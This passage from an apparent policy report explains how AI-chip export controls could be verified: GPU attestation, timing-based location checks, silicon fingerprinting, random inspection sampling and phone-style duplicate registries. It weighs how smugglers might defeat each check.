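Suppose an inspector wants to check the GPU on module 0932, which the records place in server S-2207 in Oslo.

1. The inspector's computer, the verifier, generates a random number and sends it to the server. Engineers call this number a nonce. Intel (2026), which runs a service for checking NVIDIA's GPUs, uses one of 32 bytes.
2. The server passes the number to the GPU. The GPU puts it in a report, along with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs the report.
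3. The server sends back the report and the GPU's chain of certificates.
4. The verifier checks that the number in the report is the one it sent.
5. It checks the signature against the public key in the GPU's certificate.
6. It follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root.
7. It asks NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain is on the revocation list, the list of certificates that NVIDIA has withdrawn.
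8. It looks up the GPU's certificate in the reference list, which should lead to module 0932.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. If the verifier sent the same number every month, the company in Oslo could save one answer, sell the GPU and keep sending the saved answer. If the verifier used a predictable number, such as the date, the company could have the GPU sign every date for the next five years, about 1,800 reports, before shipping it abroad. The verifier should also set a deadline, or the company could take a week to get the number to wherever the GPU has gone.

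Revocation checks need the same protection. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results its verification software returns, includes a check that the revocation reply contains a fresh number. Without this check, an owner could replay a reply from before NVIDIA withdrew the certificate.

Revocation matters because a device certificate may never expire. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the certificate is valid until 31 December 9999. A GPU with a revoked certificate could still run calculations but would no longer pass attestation. NVIDIA also allows a temporary hold, which produces a warning. A registry could ask for a hold when a chip goes missing and have it lifted if the chip is found.

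### Linking the certificate to a module

Without the lookup in step 8, the exchange shows only that a genuine NVIDIA GPU responded. If the company had sold module 0932 and put another genuine module in its slot, the first seven steps would still succeed.

The lookup requires a table that links each certificate to a module serial number. The results listed in *GPU Claims* include the hardware model and a "universal entity ID" (a 48-digit number in Intel's sample), but no serial number. Only the oldest version of the results includes the UUID. NVIDIA doesn't explain in *GPU Claims* how the entity ID relates to the number on the module's tag, so a registry would need that information from the company.

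NVIDIA could compile the table in the factory, where it has access to both the GPU and the board. According to its networking documentation, NVIDIA already runs a public web service that supplies certificates for attestation, so publishing the table shouldn't be technically difficult. Otherwise, an inspector could record the certificate and the serial number together when the owner installs the module. That record can't show that the right GPU arrived, but it would reveal a later swap. If a repair shop moved the GPU to another board, someone would have to update the table.

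The table also has to contain the right certificate from the chain. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives the example of a BlueField-3 network card, which signs its reports with the key belonging to the last certificate in the chain. That certificate contains a hash of the card's running firmware, so it changes when the firmware does. NVIDIA's GPU software also compares a firmware hash in the certificate with the report, which suggests that GPUs work in a similar way. A registry that stored only the last certificate might lose track of a GPU after a firmware update, so the registry should store a certificate from higher in the chain that belongs to the chip permanently.

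### What current GPUs support

The security of the exchange depends partly on where the device key was created. If the chip generates its own key, no copy needs to exist outside it, but if a factory computer generates the key and writes it into the chip, somebody could keep a copy. In its announcement of Fleet Intelligence, its optional monitoring service, NVIDIA describes on-device certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root, but not how it creates the keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* inferred that each key is stored in a fuse from manufacture, which is compatible with either method.

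Governments that rely on these keys would want to know which method NVIDIA uses. They would also have to trust the company's certificates, because anyone with control of its signing keys could certify a GPU that doesn't exist. A published commitment to the list of device certificates, like the one Cankaya proposes for die identifiers, would make it much harder to add a nonexistent GPU to an old batch.

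The messages follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets a server query components from different manufacturers in the same way. It has separate commands to request a certificate, challenge a device and collect signed measurements (here, hashes of firmware and settings). NVIDIA (2025) lists these commands for its network devices, which use 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures. *GPU Claims* also mentions SPDM for GPUs. Because the GPU signs its report, it matters little which program on the server collects it.

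Most operators would leave the checking to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the hashes in the report with reference values for genuine firmware and returns a result signed by NVIDIA. Intel's service forwards GPU reports to NVIDIA's and checks the signature on the result. One request can cover eight GPUs, so a data centre with 10,000 would need 1,250 requests. Intel can also check the reports locally, but it still gets the reference values and the revocation status from NVIDIA. An inspector should check NVIDIA's signature too, because an owner could easily fake a passing result on a dashboard.

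Attestation for these GPUs began as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine. NVIDIA's older toolkit worked only with an H100 or later GPU in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the server. The newer toolkit can also collect reports outside confidential computing. Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026 according to Converge Digest (2026), uses this toolkit to check GPUs daily or on demand.

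| GPU generation | Confidential mode, with Intel's service | Ordinary mode, with Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No, monitoring only |
| Blackwell (B100, B200) | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Not on Intel's list | Yes |

The gap for Hopper matters because many known smuggling cases involve H100s, H200s and H800s. An inspector could ask the owner to restart a Hopper server in confidential mode, but the server would need a central processor that supports that mode, and the owner would have to interrupt whatever was running.

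### What a valid answer proves

A valid answer proves that a device holding this key responded after the verifier sent the number. If the reference list is right, the key belongs to the GPU on module 0932. The firmware hashes also help, because a GPU running NVIDIA's own firmware is less likely to report a false model or memory size.

The model name in the report may be less specific than an export licence requires. In Intel's sample it is GB100, which refers to a chip design, rather than a product such as B200. If Hopper reports follow the same pattern, the H100, H200 and H800 could all appear under the same name, and the inspector would need the reference list or a speed test to tell them apart.

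A verifier can also use the exchange to count GPUs if it requires a different certificate from each one. A company that had to show the authorities 1,000 GPUs but had only 900 couldn't make up the difference by having one GPU answer 100 more times, because the verifier would see the same certificate each time.

### Relays

The exchange doesn't show where the GPU is. If the company in Oslo has moved module 0932 abroad and relays the random number to it, all eight steps still succeed, including the lookup, because the right GPU answered. Forwarding is also normal in a data centre. Intel notes that the GPU may be on a remote server, as long as its driver runs there too.

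An inspector in the room can disconnect the server from the network before sending the number. NVIDIA's command-line tool can collect a GPU's report and check a saved report later, so the inspector can verify the signature on a laptop and check for revocation afterwards. It's better to disconnect the server itself than the whole building, because otherwise a GPU in the next room could answer. The server could still have a hidden wireless link, so the inspector should also look inside the case.

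A remote verifier can't unplug anything, and Fleet Intelligence's location labels don't help much. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, a page of the service's user guide, the operator's own software supplies the "compute zone" that groups machines by place, so a GPU is listed under Oslo because its operator chose that label. The GPU's response time is better evidence of its location.

### Timing the reply

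To turn a reply time into a distance limit, the verifier multiplies the round-trip time by the signal's speed and halves the result, because the signal travels there and back. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a 10 ms round trip puts the responder within 1,500 km. At typical fibre speed the limit is about 1,000 km, but this is less certain because radio and laser links can be faster than fibre.

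*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through an example with a timing server in Osaka and a Japanese company that says its chip is in Tokyo. IAPS uses measured times between data centres and treats them as one-way, so they don't need halving. The last column below shows the same calculation at the speed of light in a vacuum.

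| Where the chip really is | One-way time to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If the signal is assumed to travel at fibre speed, the Tokyo chip must be too close to Osaka to be in China. If it is assumed to travel at light speed, the chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so an honest owner in Tokyo couldn't prove that the chip wasn't there. A timing server in Tokyo would solve this, but IAPS found in its trials that honest chips would often fail the test under the stricter light-speed assumption, perhaps more than half the time.

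The reply from Shanghai shows that the chip could be in China but doesn't prove that it is. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS cites data from Moscow that travelled 11,050 km to reach New York, 7,500 km away. It also found that traffic between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer on average than traffic between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. A slow reply is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not enough to support an accusation.

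Deliberate delays do no harm if the verifier counts only fast replies as evidence of location. More elaborate methods estimate a chip's position from its response times to several servers, so added delays can mislead them. IAPS cites 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues that moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. For export controls, it's usually enough to know whether the chip could be in a restricted country, so the simpler method seems better.

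Even the simple method is difficult near some borders. Gdańsk, Poland, is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, Russia, so a server in Gdańsk would need a reply within about 0.7 ms to rule out that the chip is in Kaliningrad, assuming signals travel at light speed. Few internet connections are that fast unless both ends are in the same city. The timing servers also have to be secure, because an attacker who controlled one could report any time they liked.

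The time the GPU takes to produce its signature also raises the distance limit, by 150 km per millisecond at light speed. If a signed report took 200 ms, the limit would be 30,000 km, which would rule out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a GPU that signed faster than expected might be further away than the calculated limit.

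Distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum published in 1993, keeps the signature out of the timed part. In a simple version, the GPU picks a secret random value and sends its hash. The verifier starts the clock and sends a second random value, and the GPU combines the two with a very quick operation and returns the result. The GPU waits until the clock stops to reveal its secret value and sign a record of everything both sides sent. To answer for a distant GPU, a computer near the verifier would have to guess a long random value correctly. The results in *GPU Claims* don't include a response time, so NVIDIA would probably have to add something like distance bounding to its firmware.

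Running the timing servers should be fairly cheap. IAPS thinks several dozen would cover the world, and very tentatively estimates that each would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. At those prices, forty servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. This doesn't include NVIDIA's work on the firmware or the time officials would spend following up slow replies.

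### If someone copies the key

Timing measures the distance to the key, which may not be where the GPU is. If someone extracted the key from module 0932, they could leave it in a small computer in Oslo and send the GPU anywhere. The signature, the lookup and the response time would all still be correct. IAPS states that its scheme works only if the chip keeps its key secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this assumption weak enough that they propose identifying GPUs by their physical fingerprints instead.

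In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys, in some cases attestation keys, from Intel and AMD processors. Both companies responded that their products were not designed to withstand such physical attacks. The keys came from central processors, so the research doesn't show that anyone can extract a device key from an NVIDIA GPU. The attacks do weaken confidential mode, where trust in the GPU depends on the processor.

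The companies' decision to exclude physical attacks makes sense for cloud customers, who worry mostly about malicious software and assume that the data centre is physically secure. But a smuggler owns the GPU and can keep it in a laboratory for as long as necessary, so physical attacks are the most relevant kind.

Smugglers would still have a harder task than researchers. They have to deliver a working GPU to the customer, and they have to repeat the extraction for every GPU because each has its own key. The baseboards in the Hsu case cost about $22,500 per GPU. At that price, a smuggler could absorb a few hundred dollars per GPU for extraction, but losing one GPU in three would be a serious expense. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost or failure rate of extracting keys from NVIDIA's GPUs.

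A verifier can sometimes detect a copied key. If a server in Oslo receives an answer signed with the key within 10 ms and, a minute later, a server in Singapore does too, at least two devices must hold the key, and NVIDIA can revoke the certificate. Smugglers can avoid this by keeping the GPU abroad from ever answering. The verifier could then ask the device in Oslo to do a large calculation based on the random number, as in the speed tests, which a small computer couldn't finish in time. Another GPU could do the calculation for it, but the smugglers would have to buy that GPU and keep it in Oslo.

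### Existing chips or new hardware

The main argument for using existing chips is speed. IAPS thinks that the security processors already in NVIDIA's GPUs, and probably in AMD's, could support location checks after a firmware update. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop new governance hardware, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari also warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to require the hardware.

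Existing chips have two problems that a firmware update may not fix. Their designers didn't set out to protect the key from a determined owner. An owner can also decline to run the software, and lawmakers disagree about whether to make location checks compulsory. New hardware could address both problems. Ansari describes a design in which a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure, monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and can enforce limits on its use. But the sealed processor would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce performance.

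Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to be tamper-evident, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and inspections. This is reasonable for an international agreement under which inspectors return to the same data centres. It's less convincing for smuggling, because an inspector may never see the GPU after someone has opened it. For exported chips, the aim should be a key that nobody can extract without ruining the GPU.

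Imperfect checks would still catch people who don't prepare for them. IAPS compares such checks to spam filters, which are useful even though skilled spammers get through. Smugglers would adapt, but they would need engineers to do so, whereas those in the two American prosecutions allegedly relied on stickers and a hair dryer. A non-working replica can't sign anything, so the brokers in the Supermicro case would have needed to relay each question to a real server in China, and a timing server near the warehouse would have detected the delay.

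The greater danger is that governments will trust the checks too much. IAPS suggests that location checks could reduce the need for broad export bans, which would be good for trade. But if officials approved large exports to risky destinations because the chips could sign for their location, one reliable way to extract keys could leave all of those exports vulnerable at once. It would be safer to relax licences only where inspectors can also visit and open the servers.

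## Recognising a chip by its physical differences

A smuggler may be able to extract a device key but can't move the small manufacturing differences in the chip's silicon to another computer. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method, which relies on those differences, recognised 24 GPUs of one model almost perfectly. Nobody has yet solved the much harder problem of recognising millions of GPUs over years of use, against owners who want to cheat.

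### Why identical chips differ

A foundry prints every die of a design from the same pattern, but the transistors and wires are never exactly alike from one die to the next. The differences are too small to change the results of a calculation, but they can slightly change how long it takes.

Physical differences between chips also affect static memory (SRAM), the fast kind inside processors. Each SRAM cell contains two small circuits that push each other into opposite states. When the power comes on, a slight mismatch between them determines whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. *Implementation of password manager with sram-based physical unclonable function* (2020) attributes the mismatch to manufacturing variation. Many cells start with the same value each time, so a large block of them gives a pattern characteristic of one chip.

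A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns a chip's physical differences into a response or a key. The verifier sends a challenge, and the response depends on both the challenge and the individual chip. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes one design in which the circuit stops refreshing part of a computer's main memory, and the response depends on which cells lose their charge within a set time. A few cells may behave differently on each attempt, and a key with one wrong bit is useless, so a PUF that produces a key also needs error correction.

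"Unclonable" describes a PUF's hardware, but its responses can still be copied. Anyone who reads an SRAM PUF's start-up pattern once has all of its possible responses. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025) classes SRAM PUFs as weak because the number of possible responses grows only in proportion to the amount of memory. A strong PUF has far too many challenges for anyone to record all the responses.

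A test program can fingerprint a GPU without a special circuit. It runs ordinary calculations and records how long they take or in what order they finish. This could work on GPUs that customers already own, whereas a purpose-built PUF would require a new chip design. The drawback is that the owner controls the machine that runs the program, while a designer could put a PUF inside the chip's protected boundary.

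Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model, as speed tests do. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small differences in how GPU models round the results of arithmetic. Every GPU of a given model rounds in the same way.

### Enrolment and comparison

Somebody first has to enrol a chip, which means measuring it and storing the result with its identifier. To recognise the chip later, a verifier repeats the measurement and calculates the distance between the two readings, a number that is small when they are similar.

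In an invented example, a GPU's enrolled reading is 12, 7, 9, 15, 4, and a new reading of the same GPU is 12, 8, 9, 14, 4. The absolute differences at each position add up to a distance of 2. Another GPU of the same model gives 9, 11, 8, 10, 7, a distance of 16 from the enrolled reading. Readings of one chip differ because of noise, while readings of different chips also differ because of manufacturing differences. The method works if the distance between readings of the same chip is nearly always smaller than the distance between readings of different chips.

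The verifier accepts a chip if the distance is below a chosen threshold. Accepting the wrong chip is a false match, and refusing the right one is a false rejection. Lowering the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections. The table below assumes that distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, centred on 100 for readings of the same chip and on 200 for readings of different chips.

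| Threshold | False rejections | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 140 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 120 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 105 | 40% | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Limiting false matches to one in a million here means rejecting the genuine chip 40% of the time. If the verifier allows five attempts and the noise in each reading is independent, a genuine chip fails all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), while the false-match rate rises to at most five in a million.

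The right threshold for accepting a match depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false rejection might send an inspector on an unnecessary visit, while a false match could let a swapped GPU go unnoticed for years.

### From web tracking to AI chips

GPU fingerprinting developed largely as a way to track people on the web, or to warn them about such tracking. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) timed how long a computer's GPU took to draw simple graphics in a browser. In the laboratory, its software identified the right PC among ten identical ones with NVIDIA GTX 1650 cards 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its best result on 23 PCs with one type of Intel graphics was 63.7%, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

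The researchers also checked that they were measuring the chip and not the rest of the computer. They swapped the hard drives of two PCs, and the software still identified each machine correctly. They then swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, and the identification moved with the processors.

Results were much worse outside the laboratory, where the researchers collected data from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. The software's first guess was right 5.4% of the time with one enrolment session per device, and 9.2% of the time with ten. Random guessing would have been right 0.05% of the time, so the signal was real but too weak for an inspector to rely on. The volunteers' computers were running other programs, restarting and installing updates, and the software had to tell apart far more devices than in the laboratory.

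*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) reports better results from the way a GPU schedules its work. The method re-identified a device from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy. In an analysis of more than two million fingerprints, accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. Tee and Happel built on this method for data-centre GPUs.

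### The test on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel make the GPU's processor cores race each other. Each core runs one thread, a single sequence of instructions, which waits for a short, randomly chosen time and then adds one to a counter that all the cores share. The value a thread reads from the counter gives its place in the race. The program runs many rounds, and the places from all the cores form the fingerprint.

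The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that sets the delays and determines which thread runs on each core. A new seed therefore gives a different fingerprint on the same GPU. Tee and Happel improved the program largely by trial and error, because the internal details of GPUs are proprietary.

The experiment used 24 NVIDIA H200s rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. The program ran ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, giving 480 readings of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight readings served as the enrolment and the other two as later checks, and the results were averaged over the different ways of dividing the ten.

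For each check, Tee and Happel looked for the closest of the 192 enrolled readings with the same seed. It belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Most of the difficulty came from occasional readings that were unusually far from others of the same GPU. When they took two readings and used whichever had the closer match, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). The "up to 100%" in their abstract refers to this result. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

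This is a good result for a first attempt, particularly since they compared distances directly, without training any software to recognise the GPUs. But a search for the closest match always returns one of the 24, even if the GPU being tested isn't among them. To detect a swap, a verifier needs a distance threshold and its error rates, which the accuracy figures don't provide.

The sample is also too small to show that false matches are rare. The 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs, so even if a threshold had separated every pair perfectly, the result would show only that the false-match rate was probably below about 1%. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million pairs without an error. That requires at least 2,450 GPUs, and probably more, because pairs that share a GPU aren't independent. A single large data centre has enough GPUs, and each reading takes seconds, so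 a cloud company could run the experiment fairly cheaply.

### Maps of the cache

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measures how long the cores of an L40, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, wait for data from the cache, a fast memory they all share. Some cores wait longer because they sit farther from the cache. The average wait ranged from 250 to 307 clock cycles depending on the core, while repeated measurements typically varied by only 0.006 cycles.

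They then measured a second L40. Its average wait was almost the same, at 277.8 cycles against 277.5, but the waits of individual cores differed much more, with a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles. Software trained on these measurements told the two cards apart every time, and neither card's map changed after an hour at full load.

The measurements are very precise, but two cards are too few to show how many different maps exist. The L40's design has 144 cores, and the finished product uses 142. If different cards have different cores switched off, the numbering of the rest may shift, which could explain part of the difference between the maps. Two cores can be left out of 144 in only 10,296 ways, so if this were the main cause, about a hundred cards in a million would share each pattern on average. The two cards also ran different driver versions, which could be another cause. Measuring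 a few dozen L40s with the same driver would show how much either explanation matters.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) kept a rented RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, and its map hardly changed. They also report telling two Blackwell dies apart with 100% accuracy, one in an RTX 5090 and the other in an RTX PRO 6000. Because these are different products, the result doesn't show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model, as they acknowledge.

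The maps may be more immediately useful for checking a chip's model. A B200's cores split into two groups of 74, one for each of its dies, and fetching data from the other die took about 30 cycles longer. An older V100 showed no such split. This difference might help detect a B300 passed off as a one-die B30A without opening the package, but an inspector couldn't count dies from the delay alone, because the H200, which also has one die, showed a 31-cycle penalty between two halves of its cache.

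### Checking one identity or searching for it

A verifier can use a fingerprint to check a GPU's reported identity or to find which GPU in a registry it is, and the second task is far harder at scale. If a GPU reports that it is module 0932, the verifier compares it with the one fingerprint enrolled for that module. With a false-match rate of one in a million, a different GPU would pass this check once in a million tries, however many chips the registry lists.

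If the GPU has lost its label and its reported number can't be trusted, the verifier may have to search the whole list. At a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, checking the GPU against a million other chips gives one false match on average, and a 63% chance of at least one. If the GPU is on the list, the search therefore returns two candidates on average, the right one and a wrong one. With ten million chips on the list, it returns about eleven.

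A company that has sold a GPU could make up for it by enrolling another GPU under two identities. Detecting such duplicates is harder still, because the registry would have to compare every chip with every other. A million chips form about 500 billion pairs, so a false-match rate of one in a million would produce about 500,000 false matches.

The simplest remedy is to search a shorter list. In the earlier example of a registry with 68,576 missing chips, an investigator could compare an unlabelled GPU with only the missing chips. The expected number of false matches would fall to about 0.07, so a match would be a strong lead. Filtering by model or production date could shorten the list further.

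A second fingerprint can also reduce false matches. If two methods measure unrelated properties and each has a false-match rate of one in a million, both will match the wrong chip about once in a trillion comparisons. The race and the cache map may be related, though, since a core's distance from the cache probably affects how soon it reaches the counter. Tee and Happel suggest collecting more fingerprints per GPU as the number of GPUs grows, which should reduce the effect of noise but won't distinguish two chips that are nearly alike.

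If a million genuine GPUs each took the test once a week and 1% failed, the registry would have 10,000 false rejections a week to investigate. An automatic retest would clear most of them if the cause was random noise rather than a lasting change in the chip.

### Heat, age and new firmware

Temperature changes the speed of circuits, so a GPU enrolled in a cool factory may have a different fingerprint in a hot data centre. Tee and Happel haven't tested this, but they propose enrolling each GPU over a range of conditions, or working out how the fingerprint shifts and correcting for it. The verifier could also warm up the GPU before each reading. Alpay and Alpay's RTX 5090 ran at a median of 62°C throughout, so its stability shows little about the effect of temperature changes.

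Chips also wear, and a data-centre GPU may work for five years or more. *DRAWNAPART* tested 21 PCs over 24 days. Accuracy declined slightly in Chrome but held steady in Firefox, which suggests that software caused the decline, not the silicon. Nobody seems to have published a test of AI chips over months or years. If fingerprints drift slowly, the registry could save a new reading after each successful check. The match threshold would then only have to allow for changes since the last check. The registry should also keep the original reading, because otherwise one false match would replace the genuine fingerprint with an impostor's.

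A firmware or driver update can suddenly change a GPU's readings, for example by altering clock speeds or the way the GPU distributes work. The manufacturer could test each release on a reference group of enrolled GPUs and publish any correction needed. If no correction worked for every chip, the verifier could take one reading before the update and another after it. The readings should be minutes apart, since an owner who swapped the GPU in between could blame the update for the difference.

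### Imitating the response

The owner of a smuggled GPU could pass the check with a decoy that returns the right numbers, without copying the GPU's silicon. To stop the decoy from replaying old answers, Tee and Happel would send a new, unpredictable seed for every check, as attestation uses a new random number each time.

The owner could instead try to predict the response to a new seed, and the cache maps look vulnerable to this. Alpay and Başaran found that one number for each core and one for each part of the cache explained 87% of the variation, and that adding a simple term raised this to 98%. That regularity would help a decoy answer for parts of the cache for which it had no measurements. A race between more than a hundred cores may be harder to predict, but nobody has shown that it is. Tee and Happel say that to establish this, testers would need to try repeatedly to break the method,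 preferably with inside knowledge from the manufacturer.

They also propose developing many test programs and keeping some unused, so that an owner who had learned to imitate every known program would still risk facing a new one at the next check. This would deter some people, but it's less secure than a digital signature, which remains hard to forge even when everyone knows how it works. The verifier could require both, so that the owner would need the device key as well as a good imitation.

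Relays are a particular problem for remote checks because the race takes so long. If an owner sped up the 2.9-second program by 1%, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, it would finish 29 milliseconds early, enough to hide another 4,350 km of distance at the speed of light. Until somebody designs a much shorter test with a very consistent running time, this method is better suited to in-person inspections.

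### Enrolling chips before they are sold

A chip has to be enrolled while a trusted party still holds it. If the buyer takes the first reading, the registry's operator can't tell whether it came from the right GPU. Tee and Happel therefore want manufacturers to enrol chips before sale, which would mean persuading or requiring NVIDIA to add a step to its production tests.

Each check needs a new seed, because a decoy could store the answer to any seed the verifier had used before. Enrolment time therefore depends on the number of checks planned. Weekly checks for five years need 260 seeds. With eight readings per seed, as in the H200 test, enrolment would take about an hour and 40 minutes per GPU. Enrolment for daily checks would take nearly 12 hours. Factories could run many GPUs at once, and fewer readings per seed might be enough, but an hour or more of extra testing for every GPU is a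 significant burden.

Unlike public keys, the enrolled responses would have to stay secret, because anyone who stole the unused ones could load them into a decoy. The registry could divide the responses among several organisations, so that a thief who broke into one would get only part of the set.

Millions of AI chips are already with their owners. An inspector could enrol these during a visit by recording each chip's fingerprint, its module serial number and a signature from its device key. Like a certificate first recorded at installation, the fingerprint would reveal only swaps made after it was recorded. It would be most useful in data centres that inspectors expect to revisit, and of little use for GPUs that smugglers have already moved.

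## Choosing how many chips to check and judging a mismatch

Inspectors will usually have time to run the slower checks, such as opening a server or fingerprinting a GPU, on only a sample of the declared chips. The sample can be surprisingly small if it is chosen at random. Deciding what a mismatch means is harder, because most mismatches in a mostly honest data centre may be clerical errors.

### The chance of finding a replica

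If a share p of the declared chips are replicas, a chip picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − p. The probability that n random picks are all genuine is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one replica is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an owner declares 10,000 chips and 2% are replicas, 150 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one replica (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If half the chips are replicas, five checks have a 97% chance.

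| Share of replicas | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of chips hardly matters. If 2% of a million chips were replicas, 150 checks would still find one about 95% of the time. But if the owner had only 200 replicas among the million, the share would be 0.02% and the inspectors would need about 15,000 checks. (For small stocks the true chance is slightly better than the formula gives, because inspectors don't pick the same chip twice.)

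An audit that finds no mismatches can still miss some cheating. An owner who had sold 50 of the 10,000 chips and replaced them with replicas would pass 150 checks about 47% of the time. At the $22,500 per GPU that Hsu paid for his first baseboards, those 50 chips would be worth about $1.1 million.

Checking one GPU in each of 150 servers is better than checking all 152 GPUs in 19 servers. Opening only 19 servers saves time, but it is a much weaker test if the replicas fill whole servers. If 2% of the servers are false, a random sample of 19 includes a false one only 32% of the time. Opening 150 servers would take one person about 38 hours at 15 minutes per server.

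The formula also assumes that a check exposes every replica it is used on. If it exposes only a share d of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. Suppose half the stock is replicas, and reading a label exposes one replica in 100. Reading 100 labels would then have a 39% chance of finding a replica, while opening five cases would have a 97% chance if opening a case always exposes a replica. So if a warehouse full of replicas passes an audit, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case, it is more likely that the checks were too shallow or the owner influenced which servers the inspectors saw than that the sample was too small.

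### Who chooses the sample

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a procedure in which the owner first declares the identifiers of all the chips at a site. Inspectors then choose a random sample of those identifiers, and the owner has to produce the corresponding chips. The declaration has to come first because an owner who knew the sample in advance could prepare those chips and fake the rest.

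An owner could claim to have just shipped out any chip that inspectors asked for. Baker proposes requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Inspectors would also count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers of some they pick there. These checks reveal chips that the owner never declared, in addition to the missing chips found by working from the list of declared chips.

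Baker recommends short notice and random timing for many inspections. Countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the stricter form of nuclear inspections, can get as little as two hours' warning, down from 24. The US Chip Security Act may be less demanding. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which would let owners move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, and the word "periodic" would still allow officials to order surprise visits, though it wouldn't require them.

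### Why duplicates are harder to find

An inspector can identify a replica by opening it, but a device with a duplicated identifier can look normal until someone finds the other device with the same number.

Suppose there are 400 duplicated pairs, and inspectors independently select each device with a 5% probability. The chance that they check both devices in a given pair is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. On average they catch one pair (400 × 0.0025), and the chance of catching at least one is 63% (1 − 0.9975⁴⁰⁰). If those 800 devices had been replicas, the same sample would have included about 40 of them.

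Doubling the share of devices checked quadruples the number of pairs caught, but inspectors would have to check 71% of all devices to catch half the pairs. Keeping old readings lets them catch more pairs without checking more devices each year. Inspectors who check a different 5% of devices each year for four years catch four pairs on average if they compare only readings from the same year, and 16 if they pool all the readings, which cover 20% of devices. Some devices may have lawfully moved between readings, so inspectors would need to check the transfer records for each match.

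With a chip registry, inspectors often do not need to check the second device. If the registry lists module 0417 in Santiago, an inspector who finds that number in Nairobi knows that something is wrong without going to Santiago.

Universal check-in, which requires every device to report its identifier on the same day, would reveal all 400 pairs. A computer can find repeated numbers in a list of ten million in seconds. But a pair shows up only if both devices report, and a smuggler can stop the diverted one from reporting.

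### How phone registries find copied numbers

Mobile networks already come close to universal check-in, because a phone sends its IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity) number when it connects. *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020), a report from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, explains that the first eight digits identify the make and model and the next six identify the individual phone. A final check digit, calculated from the others, helps catch typing errors. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, allocates the first eight digits, so a network can recognise a model number that GSMA never issued.

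Copied numbers can be very common. ITU cites an estimate by the chip designer Qualcomm that 10% to 25% of the devices on a typical network share an IMEI. In Colombia, a 2016 analysis found that almost 13% of IMEIs had appeared with three or more phone numbers in 30 days, though some of these IMEIs probably belonged to phones used with several SIM cards. The number of duplicates fell sharply after Colombia began controlling them in 2017.

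Pakistan's registry, the Device Identification Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS), has been fully operational since January 2019. Every day, the mobile operators upload a list of which IMEI used which SIM card, phone number and type of network. Khalid (2023), in *Device Homologation Best Practice*, a presentation by an official at the country's regulator, describes two tests:

- DIRBS marks an IMEI as a duplicate if it appears with at least eight phone numbers in 30 days and the average is above 2.5. At 60 or more phone numbers, it becomes a "duplicate large".
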